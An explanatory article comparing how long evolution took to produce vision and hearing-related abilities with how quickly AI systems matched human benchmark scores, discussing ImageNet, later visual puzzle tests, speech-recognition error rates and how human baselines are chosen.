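# AI progress and evolutionary timescales: which human abilities machines have matched quickly, and what that means for forecasts

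## What is compared: evolutionary time and engineering time

Since the 1970s, writers on AI have compared the time natural selection took to produce an ability with the time engineers took to build a machine that has it. They have done this for abilities such as recognising objects, understanding speech, planning and walking, usually to forecast AI progress. If machines have matched some human abilities in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took, that might indicate how soon they will match the others.

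The simplest version of the argument starts with vision. Animals have had eyes for some 500 million years. Engineers began trying to make computers see around 1960, and about 60 years later computers could name the objects in photographs as accurately as people on some tests. On this argument, AI is retracing evolution's path several million times faster. Since most of what sets humans apart evolved long after eyes, AI may soon match the remaining human abilities too.

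### The dates

The evolutionary age of an ability is how long ago the ability, or the organ it depends on, first appeared in the human lineage. Some of these ages are much less certain than the argument makes them seem.

| What appeared | How long ago | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems | 580–587 million years, or 709–745 million | Last common ancestor of jellyfish, insects and vertebrates |
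| Eyes that form images | At least 518 million years | Oldest known fossil vertebrates |
| Mammals | 315–330 million years; about 175 million at the latest | Split from the reptile line; existence of the group that includes all living mammals |
| Split from chimpanzees | 5.5–6.3 million years | Separation of the two lineages |
| Language | At least 135,000 years, perhaps 500,000 | Capacity for language, not first use |
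| Writing | About 5,300 years | Earliest script in Mesopotamia |
| Formal mathematics | About 2,400 years | Greek proofs from stated assumptions |

The two dates for nervous systems come from an ongoing dispute about molecular clocks. Biologists count the genetic differences between living species and use fossils to convert the count into years. The oldest fossil of a group sets its minimum age. A maximum is harder to set because it relies on finding a deposit that preserved soft tissue well but contains no member of the group. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) based its maximum on the Weng'an fossils of China, which are about 587 million years old, and arrived at the younger range. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and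 colleagues, 2026) examined a Mongolian deposit with similar preservation and similar microfossils. That deposit also lacks definite animals, even though it formed less than 550 million years ago, when animals certainly existed, so their absence from Weng'an is weak evidence that they had not yet evolved. Using older rocks for the maximum dates the same ancestor to 709 to 745 million years ago, give or take another 26 to 48 million.

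Body fossils cannot distinguish between the two, since the oldest definite animal fossil is about 574 million years old. It is also uncertain what to date, because comb jellies have neurons too, and according to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* it is unclear whether theirs share an origin with ours.

The date for eyes is a minimum based on fossils. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two species of early fish in *Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period* and concluded that the animals probably had four image-forming eyes, two at the sides and two on top of the head. The date for mammals depends on how they are defined. *The decline and fall of the mammalian stem* gives the date of the split from the reptile line, and *Early diversification of growth and developmental strategies in Jurassic mammals* gives the latest date for the origin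 of the living group. The chimpanzee date comes from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*.

Language leaves no fossils, so researchers have to infer its age indirectly. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, pooled 15 genetic studies and put the earliest division among living human populations at about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. Every population on both sides of that division has full language, so the capacity must be at least that old. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argued for a much earlier origin, before the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals about half a million years ago. The two positions are logically compatible because Miyagawa and colleagues give only the latest date by which the capacity could have emerged.

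Writing and formal mathematics belong in the table with a caveat, because they are inventions that people pass on by teaching. Humans had been talking for over a hundred thousand years, with much the same brains, before they invented either.

### Three clocks

Years are one unit for comparing the speed of evolution and engineering. Others are the number of trials (generations for evolution, training steps for a machine) and the amount of computation each process performed.

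A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a computation is its total FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. For brains, researchers can only estimate how many FLOP would do the equivalent work.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the current era of computer vision, shows how much evolutionary and engineering timescales differ. Its designers trained it with about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, 128 at a time, adjusting the network roughly 840,000 times. A comparable count for evolution might assume that generations in the human line since the first vertebrate eyes averaged two years. A common rough estimate of the computation done by all animal nervous systems in our evolutionary past is 10^41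 FLOP.

| Clock | Evolution | AlexNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 518 million | 52 (1960 to 2012) | 10 million to 1 |
| Trials | 260 million generations | 840,000 adjustments | 300 to 1 |
| Computation | 10^41 FLOP | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 to 1 |

None of these ratios is very reliable by itself. The computation figure covers everything nervous systems did, not only vision. The trial count treats each generation as one trial, but a generation of a million animals is closer to a million trials, which would raise the ratio from 300 to 300 million. For machines, the years cover the whole history of the field, while the computation and trial figures cover one training run and omit the failed experiments before it. Still, no plausible correction would make the three ratios similar.

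The two ratios also change at different rates. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* compares AlexNet with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose Google model that came 11 years later and took 100 million times more training compute. Replacing AlexNet with Gemini divides the computation ratio by 100 million but reduces the ratio in years by less than a fifth.

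The computation a task requires also falls as methods improve, which is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses a 2022 estimate for computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78. At the central rate, the computation needed for a given result shrinks about 2.5-fold each year and 10,000-fold in a decade. AlexNet's 5 × 10^17 FLOP was the computation needed for that performance with 2012 methods, so it is a poor guide to what vision requires in general.

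### Elapsed time and time needed

Even if the dates were exact and everyone agreed on years as the unit, 500 million years would be the wrong figure for the argument, because it is the age of eyes rather than the time evolution took to make them. The gap between the first nervous systems and the first known vertebrate eyes is at most about 70 million years on the dates of Carlisle and colleagues, and roughly 190 to 230 million on the central estimates of Lole Durbin and colleagues. Counting the full 500 million years as the time evolution took to produce human vision would include long stretches in which nothing pushed eyes towards human vision in particular.

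Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, whether or not it increases intelligence. Neurons use a lot of energy, so a larger brain spreads only where its benefits outweigh the extra food it requires. Over the same period, selection was also changing immune systems, limbs, teeth and the rest of the body, so the time it took is not directly comparable to 60 years of engineering work on vision alone.

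Some abilities may not have been able to evolve until conditions were right. Carlisle and colleagues point out that, if the younger dates are right, animals diversified as the oceans gained oxygen. Budd (2015), in *Early animal evolution and the origins of nervous systems*, likewise linked the first nervous systems to changing environments in the sea and on the sea floor, and warned that an environment can limit how complex an animal's behaviour becomes, even if its nervous system could support more. If that is right, part of the delay before nervous systems evolved was due to chemistry and ecology rather than to the difficulty of designing a nervous system. The older dates weaken the case, since they put the first neurons more than 100 million years earlier.

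Writing is a clearer example. People had the capacity for language for at least 130,000 years before anyone wrote, yet children now learn to write in a few years. Nobody needed written accounts until large settlements had stores and debts to track. Ranking abilities by how late they appeared would wrongly suggest that writing is far harder for the brain than speech.

Elapsed time can also mislead in the other direction. Evolution searched in parallel across enormous populations, so a span of years understates how much searching it did. AlexNet also learned from photographs that people had labelled, so the 52 years of engineering behind it relied on human vision, which took 518 million years to evolve.

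### What "human level" means on a test

The claim that a machine sees as well as people do also needs a measurement to support it. In AI research this normally comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare a system's score with a human baseline. "Human level" is therefore well defined only as performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated test. A system that reaches it may work quite differently from those people and do much worse than they do on other tests.

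Many benchmark reports omit the information this requires. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and more than a quarter gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

The same researchers then measured how much the missing details matter. They gave 960 questions from ten benchmarks to 153 people under varying conditions. Online participants who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, answered 66.9% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the question came first and viewing time was unlimited, accuracy was 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the human score in the first condition and 6 beat it in the second. Whether most models scored above or below people therefore depended on test conditions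 that a benchmark's report would probably not mention.

Even the score participants reached without being hurried is not the highest people can achieve. On one benchmark, which asks about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants scored at most 60.6% on a sample of it. The comparison is approximate because the answer format and selection of questions differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that the participants could not zoom in.

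Researchers must also choose which people to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. This would place the machine within the human distribution, such as "better than 70% of the sample", which is more informative than just calling it human-level. For specialised tasks the natural comparison is with experts, and the details of how they are chosen and tested matter at least as much. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and how much time they had.

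A benchmark score also leaves out whether a machine answers the way people do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-level performance, which is equal accuracy, from human-like performance, which also reproduces people's doubts, disagreements and mistakes. In the study, 117 people answered questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense judgement. On average, they agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On one test, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would give. A machine with a perfect score on that test would be far above human level but would disagree with most people.

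The narrowness of tests is the larger problem for the comparison with evolution. Animals use vision to guide movement, spot predators at dusk and judge whether a branch will hold. Naming the main object in a photograph uses a small part of that ability. Comparing 500 million years of evolution with 60 years of engineering therefore sets the history of a whole sense against the history of one of its uses, which makes engineering look faster than it was by an unknown amount.

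### Three conclusions people draw

Forecasters have used these comparisons to draw conclusions about whether machines can match human abilities, in what order, and when. They often don't distinguish between these conclusions, which depend on the evidence to very different degrees.

According to the feasibility argument, human-level machine intelligence is possible, and probably within engineers' reach, because evolution, a blind process, has already produced human intelligence. The argument doesn't depend on how long evolution took, so it is equally strong whether nervous systems are 580 or 745 million years old. Its weak point is that evolution's success may have been a fluke rather than typical.

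To predict the order in which machines will match human abilities, we need only the order in which those abilities evolved, not the exact dates. The dates are disputed, but eyes are older than language on every estimate. However, the same ranking supports opposite predictions. If AI retraces evolution, machines should match old abilities such as vision first and mathematics last. The roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks expected old abilities to be the hard ones, because evolution has had longest to refine them. We can decide between these predictions only by checking which abilities machines have matched, and when.

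Forecasting dates demands the most from the comparison. Taken literally, the ratio in the plain argument (518 million years to 60) implies that machines would need about eight months to cover everything that has happened in the human line since it split from the chimpanzees'. Eight months passed and machines had not done so. More careful forecasters use the computation clock, which requires a rate of progress as well as a target. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes a calculation in which cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets together multiply the available computation by about 10^13 in the 30 years after 2020. Each of those factors is a guess about technology and money that the fossil record cannot inform, so a forecast can miss by decades even if its estimate of what evolution did is right.

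## Recognising objects in images

Vertebrates have had image-forming eyes for at least 518 million years, but such an eye may have taken less than a million years to evolve. The best-known estimate of that time comes from Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994).

### How long an eye takes to evolve

Nilsson and Pelger's model starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent layer above them and dark pigment below. The patch can detect how bright the light is but very little about where it comes from. The patch first sinks into a cup, so that cells on different sides receive light from different directions. The opening then narrows, as in a pinhole camera, which sharpens the image but dims it. Finally, protein builds up in the transparent material behind the opening until it focuses light like a lens.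 Each stage resolves slightly more detail than the one before, so natural selection would favour every step.

To estimate how long this sequence would take, they divided it into 1,829 changes of 1% in a length, a width or a protein density. Together these make a change of 1.01^1829, or about 80 million-fold. They assumed that selection was weak enough to shift the eye by only 0.005% per generation. Solving 1.00005^n = 80 million for the number of generations, n, gives about 364,000. At two years per generation, that is about 730,000 years, roughly one seven-hundredth of the time since the oldest known vertebrate eyes. If change were ten times slower, it would still take only about 7 million years.

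*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model, although people often call it a simulation. No virtual animals competed in it, and the two researchers chose the rate of change themselves. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a tool for varying their assumptions and comparing the results with the fossil record. Its preliminary analyses support the original estimate, but it cautions that the model may be too limited because it covers only the eye's geometry.

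That reservation matters for comparisons with AI because an eye supplies an image, and the nervous system has to work out what is in it. The retina does some of this work itself, which is why Hans Moravec used it to estimate the computing power of a whole brain. Engineers had cameras about a century before they had electronic computers. They lacked the image processing, and the figure of 364,000 generations is not an estimate of how long that took to evolve.

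### How a network learns to name objects

Recognising objects is hard because one object can produce endlessly different images. A dog may be near or far, in sunlight or shade, facing the camera or half hidden by a sofa. Programmers spent decades writing rules for extracting useful features from images, with limited success. Letting programs learn features from labelled examples worked better.

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point in red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. The first layer contains small filters, which are squares of numbers, called weights, a few pixels wide. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. The total is high wherever the image resembles the filter's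 pattern, such as a vertical edge. Because the network applies the same filter at every position, it can detect that pattern anywhere in the image.

The network sets negative totals to zero. In some layers, it also keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood, so slight shifts of the object make little difference. The next layer applies its own filters to the results of the first, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and textures. Later layers can respond to combinations of those, such as eyes or wheels. The last layer produces one score for each category, and the network converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

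At first the weights and the answers are random. During training, the program compares the network's probabilities with the label that a person gave each photograph. It measures the error as minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, which is 2.3 if the network gave that label a 10% chance and 0.1 if it gave 90%. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next batch of photographs. The network acquires filters for edges and ears because they help it predict the labels, although nobody tells it what an edge or an ear looks like.

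### Why the jump came in 2012

Most of the ideas behind the image-recognition networks of 2012 were already old. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network with sliding filters in 1980, basing the design on what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train such networks to read handwritten digits. Engineers therefore borrowed part of the architecture from a brain that evolution had already produced.

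They had lacked enough labelled photographs and enough computing power. ImageNet supplied the photographs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as a collection of over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, labelled by large numbers of people whom its creators recruited online. From 2010 an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these images, in 1,000 categories, and scored every team on the same hidden test images. The computing power came from graphics chips, which were developed for video games and perform many multiplications at once.

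AlexNet, whose training run the previous section compared with evolution, combined these ingredients. It had 60 million weights, compared with about 60,000 in LeCun's best-known digit reader, from 1998. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards.

The contest scored entries by top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a program's five guesses matched the official label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet reached 16.4%, while the next best team, which used the older approach of hand-designed features, had 26.2%. Both teams had the same photographs, so data alone cannot explain the difference. A year later the vast majority of entries were deep convolutional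 networks.

### The human baseline

To measure human performance, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures, and asked people to pick five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they did not know which categories existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first.

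The first annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the 2014 contest, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The second annotator practised on 100 images and then labelled 258 test images, with an error rate of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8% on that sample.

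An error rate of 5.1% became the standard for "human level" on ImageNet, although it is the score of one well-practised person. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a network with an error of 4.94%, the first published result below that figure. The lead was too small to mean much, because the person was tested on 1,500 images and their true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. ResNet, which won the ImageNet contest later that year with an error of 3.57%, was clearly ahead.

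| Top-5 error | Person or network |
|---|---|
| 28.2% | Best entry, 2010 |
| 25.8% | Best entry, 2011 |
| 19% | Median of five untrained people |
| 16.4% | AlexNet, 2012 |
| 12.0% | Annotator who practised on 100 images |
| 11.7% | Best entry, 2013 |
| 6.7% | GoogLeNet, 2014 |
| 5.1% | Annotator who practised on 500 images |
| 4.94% | He and colleagues' network, February 2015 |
| 3.57% | ResNet, 2015 |
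| 2.25% | SENet, 2017 |

The score for untrained people comes from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020). Researchers at AI Impacts tried the task themselves and had a few friends try it too. By that informal standard, machines passed people in 2012 rather than 2015.

Two people together would have been harder for the networks to match. Both annotators labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. Their mistakes overlapped little, so a group of trained people might have remained more accurate than the networks until about 2017.

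### What the label test measures

The annotators' mistakes show that much of the test depends on knowing the categories. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include more than 120 breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the first annotator's errors to fine distinctions between such animals and another 24% to forgetting that the right category was on the list. Without those errors, the annotator would have been wrong on about 2% of images. Confusing breeds accounted for only 7% of GoogLeNet's errors. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, accounted for 21%, and photographs altered with a filter for 13%. None of the annotator's errors came from failing to make out a small object.

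A network can also name an object correctly without locating it. The 2014 contest had a separate, harder task in which networks had to name the main object and draw a box around it. The lowest error rate on that task was 25.3%, almost four times the lowest for naming alone. Some objects appear mostly against distinctive backgrounds, and Russakovsky and colleagues suspected that networks were using these to guess the label.

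The test measures whether a system can match a photograph to a likely category. It does not require the system to count objects, judge distances or work out how things fit together. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

### Distorted and unusual images

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, compared how well people and neural networks recognise objects in distorted photographs. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise to stop further processing, and then chose which of 16 everyday categories it belonged to. Three networks, including GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet, classified the same images. The study used twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, and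 collected about 83,000 human responses.

People were more accurate under nearly all the distortions. Networks trained on any one distortion could beat people on it, but the skill did not transfer to others. A network trained on images with scattered black and white dots still failed on images with grey noise, which look much the same to a person.

Another paper from the same group, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), offered a reason. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a standard ResNet 22%. Texture is a good guide to the label in ordinary photographs, so training a network only to predict labels does little to make it learn shape, and noise destroys texture before shape.

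These weaknesses depended heavily on training. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues compared 90 people with 52 models on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, including sketches and silhouettes. The best models beat people on most of the sets. Many of these models had trained on far more images than the 1.2 million in ImageNet, up to a billion. People and models still tended to fail on different images, though less so as models trained on more images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a model that chose shape over texture 87% of the time.

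People in the 2021 study saw each image for only a fifth of a second, which allows roughly one pass of signals through the visual system. They would probably have done better with longer to look. Even so, the claim that networks fail on noisy or unfamiliar images where people succeed was fair in 2018 but is no longer true in general.

### Tracking, counting and spatial judgement

Researchers have since moved on to skills that the label test doesn't measure, and to multimodal language models, such as recent versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. These models accept images as well as text and answer questions about the images. At the start of 2026 they were good at questions that require education but surprisingly bad at ones that a child can answer by looking.

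*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual questions drawn from the kind of material found in children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Some ask which of several tangled lines leads to a given object, or how many blocks are in a pile when some are hidden. Others ask which piece fills a gap, or which two figures are identical. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered the full set and averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. On counting blocks, adults scored 100% and the best model scored 20.5%.

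Schoolchildren aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also answered 20 of the questions, with 20 children in each age group. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. These comparisons are rough because all the children came from one school and the test was short, but *KidVis* (2026) found a similar gap with different tasks. Children aged six and seven averaged 95.3, while GPT-5 scored 67.3.

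Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn images into something like a verbal description, which loses exact shapes and positions. In one example, Gemini had to trace three crossing lines from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins, a task people do by following each line with their eyes. Gemini described each line's route in words, switched lines at a crossing and matched two items to the wrong bins.

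Another experiment indicates that the problem lies in how these models are trained to process images, not in neural networks in general. *HueManity* (2025) hid letters and digits in patterns of coloured dots, like those in tests for colour blindness. On the easier version, people read 100% correctly, while the best of nine multimodal models read 33.6%. A ResNet, a network design from 2015, read 96.5% after training on such patterns.

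High scores on other visual tests had partly concealed these failings. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on a well-known set of university-level questions with pictures, but an earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite found that a model could score 42.9% on it without seeing the pictures. Kanade and Ganu's *Do You See Me* found that, in 29% of one leading model's correct answers, the reasoning contained mistakes about what was in the image.

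The gap on BabyVision then narrowed quickly. Moonshot AI's July 2026 model card for *Kimi K3* lists scores for five models, all above 80%.

| Test | People | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|
| HueManity, easier version (2025) | 100% | 33.6% |
| KidVis (January 2026) | 95.3, ages six and seven | 67.3, GPT-5 |
| BabyVision (January 2026) | 94.1%, adults | 49.7%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
| BabyVision (July 2026) | 94.1%, the same adults | 90.5%, Claude Fable 5, using Python |

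GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9%, 5.3 points more than GPT-5.5. Another gain of that size would put a model above the adults' score, so models released since July may well have matched it.

The last row is not directly comparable with the one above it, because the newer models could write and run Python programs. With a program, a model can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes point by point or follow a line along its pixels. On ZeroBench, a set of deliberately difficult image questions, Moonshot AI reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 23% without Python and 46% with it. The card has no BabyVision scores without Python, so the improvement since January could reflect better perception, better use of tools or both. Developers may also have trained their models on puzzles of this kind after the benchmark exposed the weakness.

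When assessing what a model can do, it hardly matters whether it gets the right answer by running a program that measures pixels. The method matters more for the comparison with evolution. A six-year-old follows a line by eye, so a model that needs a program to follow one solves the problem differently.

### Which part of vision machines have matched

In 2015, machines matched a trained person at naming the main object in a photograph. By 2021, the best machines had matched people at recognising objects in distorted pictures that the people saw for a fifth of a second. In July 2026, models with programming tools came within four points of educated adults on puzzles about tracking, counting and spatial relations. There is much less evidence about how models do on these puzzles without those tools.

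Children acquire these skills in the reverse order. Infants track moving objects within months of birth, long before they can name anything, whereas networks could distinguish 120 breeds of dog a decade before multimodal models could reliably follow one line through a tangle of others. These tests all use still pictures and give the machine time to work, so they do not measure the kind of vision that guides an animal's movements.

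## Transcribing speech

Transcribing speech draws on abilities of very different ages. The inner ear is over 400 million years old, since sharks, bony fish and land vertebrates all inherited one from a common ancestor. Many animals can pick one caller out of a noisy crowd. Turning sounds into words requires language, which only humans have.

Estimates of the age of language range from about 40,000 to 500,000 years. *What is human language, when did it evolve* puts the capacity for language at 150,000 to 200,000 years or more, for much the same reasons that Miyagawa and colleagues give for their minimum of 135,000 years. Some archaeologists prefer 40,000 years, when art became common, but their evidence is mainly European. People had also spread from Africa to other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how a capacity that evolved later could have reached everyone.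 *Dating the Origin of Language Using Phonemic Diversity* used the variety of speech sounds in living languages and also arrived at roughly the time when modern humans emerged. That date is a minimum, because a population crash could have reduced the variety of sounds and made language look younger than it is. Even if language is 500,000 years old, as Dediu and Levinson estimate, the ear is hundreds of times older.

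### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript by comparing it with a reference written by a careful person. They count the fewest word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that would turn the reference into the transcript. The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words in the reference.

Suppose someone says the ten words "I was going to call you Sunday but it rained", and a machine transcribes them as "is going to call you some day but it rained". The machine has deleted "I", substituted "is" for "was" and "some" for "Sunday", and inserted "day". Four errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 40%.

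The word error rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, found that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper sometimes got stuck repeating itself, which pushed its error rate as high as 2,161%. The measure also gives every word equal weight, so missing "not" counts the same as missing "the". *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (2025) reports that people in conversation listen more selectively, so a low error rate does not guarantee that a machine caught the words that mattered.

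### From hidden Markov models to single networks

A recogniser typically cuts a recording into overlapping slices 25 milliseconds long and measures how much energy each contains at different pitches. For decades, most systems analysed these measurements with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each one part of a speech sound, such as the start of the "s" in "Sunday". Engineers supplied a dictionary that listed the sounds in each word. The system learned from recordings what kinds of slices each state produces and how likely one state is to follow another. A separate language model, built from text, estimated the probability of each sequence of words.

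To transcribe a recording, the program searched for the words w that maximized P(w) × P(a|w), where P(w) is the probability of the words and P(a|w) is the probability of the audio a if someone spoke them. If the audio fits "some day" twice as well as "Sunday", but the language model gives "Sunday" ten times the probability at that point in the sentence, the program chooses "Sunday" because its product is five times larger.

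Around 2011, neural networks began to replace the statistical formulas that matched slices to states, while the rest of the system stayed much the same. Engineers later trained single networks "end to end", from audio to text, so that each learned pronunciation and word order together. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has an encoder that turns the audio into lists of numbers and a decoder that predicts the transcript piece by piece from those numbers and the text it has already produced. OpenAI trained the first version on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages.

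### The Switchboard dispute

Researchers first announced human-level transcription of conversation before these very large training sets existed. They used a test called Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. A companion test, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. Each test set contains about 21,000 words.

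A Microsoft team (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that its system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers. Five months later, an IBM team (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) described a better system in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, but said it had not reached human level because the transcribers the team tested made fewer errors than the system did.

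| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

The two human figures differ because the teams had the recordings transcribed in different ways. Microsoft added them to a batch that a commercial vendor was transcribing that week, without telling the transcribers that it was a test. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it. IBM's vendor knew about the experiment, chose transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions behind the official transcript. Three of them transcribed everything independently, a senior colleague checked their work, and IBM reported the best of the three scores on the test.

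The gap is widest on CallHome, mostly because Microsoft's transcribers left out more words. They omitted "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) suggested in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that this was because Microsoft's transcribers heard isolated clips, whereas IBM's had the whole conversation and could get used to the voices and unfamiliar words.

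Microsoft's system had therefore matched routine professional work but not the work of careful experts. Its lead of 0.1 points on Switchboard amounts to about 21 words and is not statistically significant. In August 2017 Xiong, Wu and colleagues, in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. On CallHome, IBM's system was still 3.5 points behind that transcriber.

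Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training recordings. Stolcke and Droppo checked the other four. Microsoft's system had an average error of 7.5% on them, against 5.9% on the 36 speakers in the training recordings, but the human transcribers' error also rose, from 6.0% to 7.7%. The four speakers were apparently harder to understand, though four is too few to be sure.

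The official transcript also contained mistakes. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct it and changed scoring rules that counted some errors twice. With these changes, a later IBM system's error rate fell from 4.6% to 2.3%, while the two best commercial human services scored 4.3% and 4.8%. The linguist could consult the human transcripts but not the machine ones, so any bias probably favoured people. By 2022, a research system was well ahead of commercial transcribers on Switchboard, although this comparison did not include IBM's hand-picked experts.

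The machine's mistakes also looked much like people's. Stolcke and Droppo asked visitors at a speech conference to tell human transcripts from machine ones by their errors, and the visitors were right in 53% of 353 attempts, barely better than guessing. But the machine often mistook "uh" for "uh-huh", which people rarely do, because "uh" means that the speaker wants to go on and "uh-huh" invites the other person to continue.

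### Noise and accents

Background noise used to reduce machines' transcription accuracy far more than people's. De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe short recordings of English sentences, with and without noise, and gave the same recordings to several speech recognisers. The noise ranged from a tenth as powerful as the speech to nearly twice as powerful.

| Words correct | Clean | Noisy |
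|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet (2019) | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (2020) | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo (2024) | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% |

All four recognisers were close to people or ahead of them on clean speech, so a test without noise would have missed most of the progress. The listeners came from "diverse backgrounds" and may not all have been native speakers, which would make the machines look better by comparison. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, avoided this problem by testing native speakers of British English. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 outperformed these listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them.

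Machines do less well when a sentence is hard to predict or the room echoes. *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals* (Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues, 2025) used sentences from clinical hearing tests to measure how much noise a listener could tolerate and still catch half the words. On unpredictable American English sentences, the largest Whisper model rated as "mildly hearing impaired". In echoing rooms, the gap between people and machine reached at least 5.9 decibels, so people could cope with about four times as much noise power. It probably helped that people can use two ears to work out where a noise is coming from.

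Languages with less training data are also harder for machines. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played Arabic sentences to Whisper and to human listeners amid the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. When the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, Whisper got 55% of words right and sighted people with normal hearing got 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten blind listeners got 85%. The exact figures need caution because the study's separate results for questions and commands do not fit these totals, but the gap between the two groups of listeners shows that "human level" depends on which people are tested.

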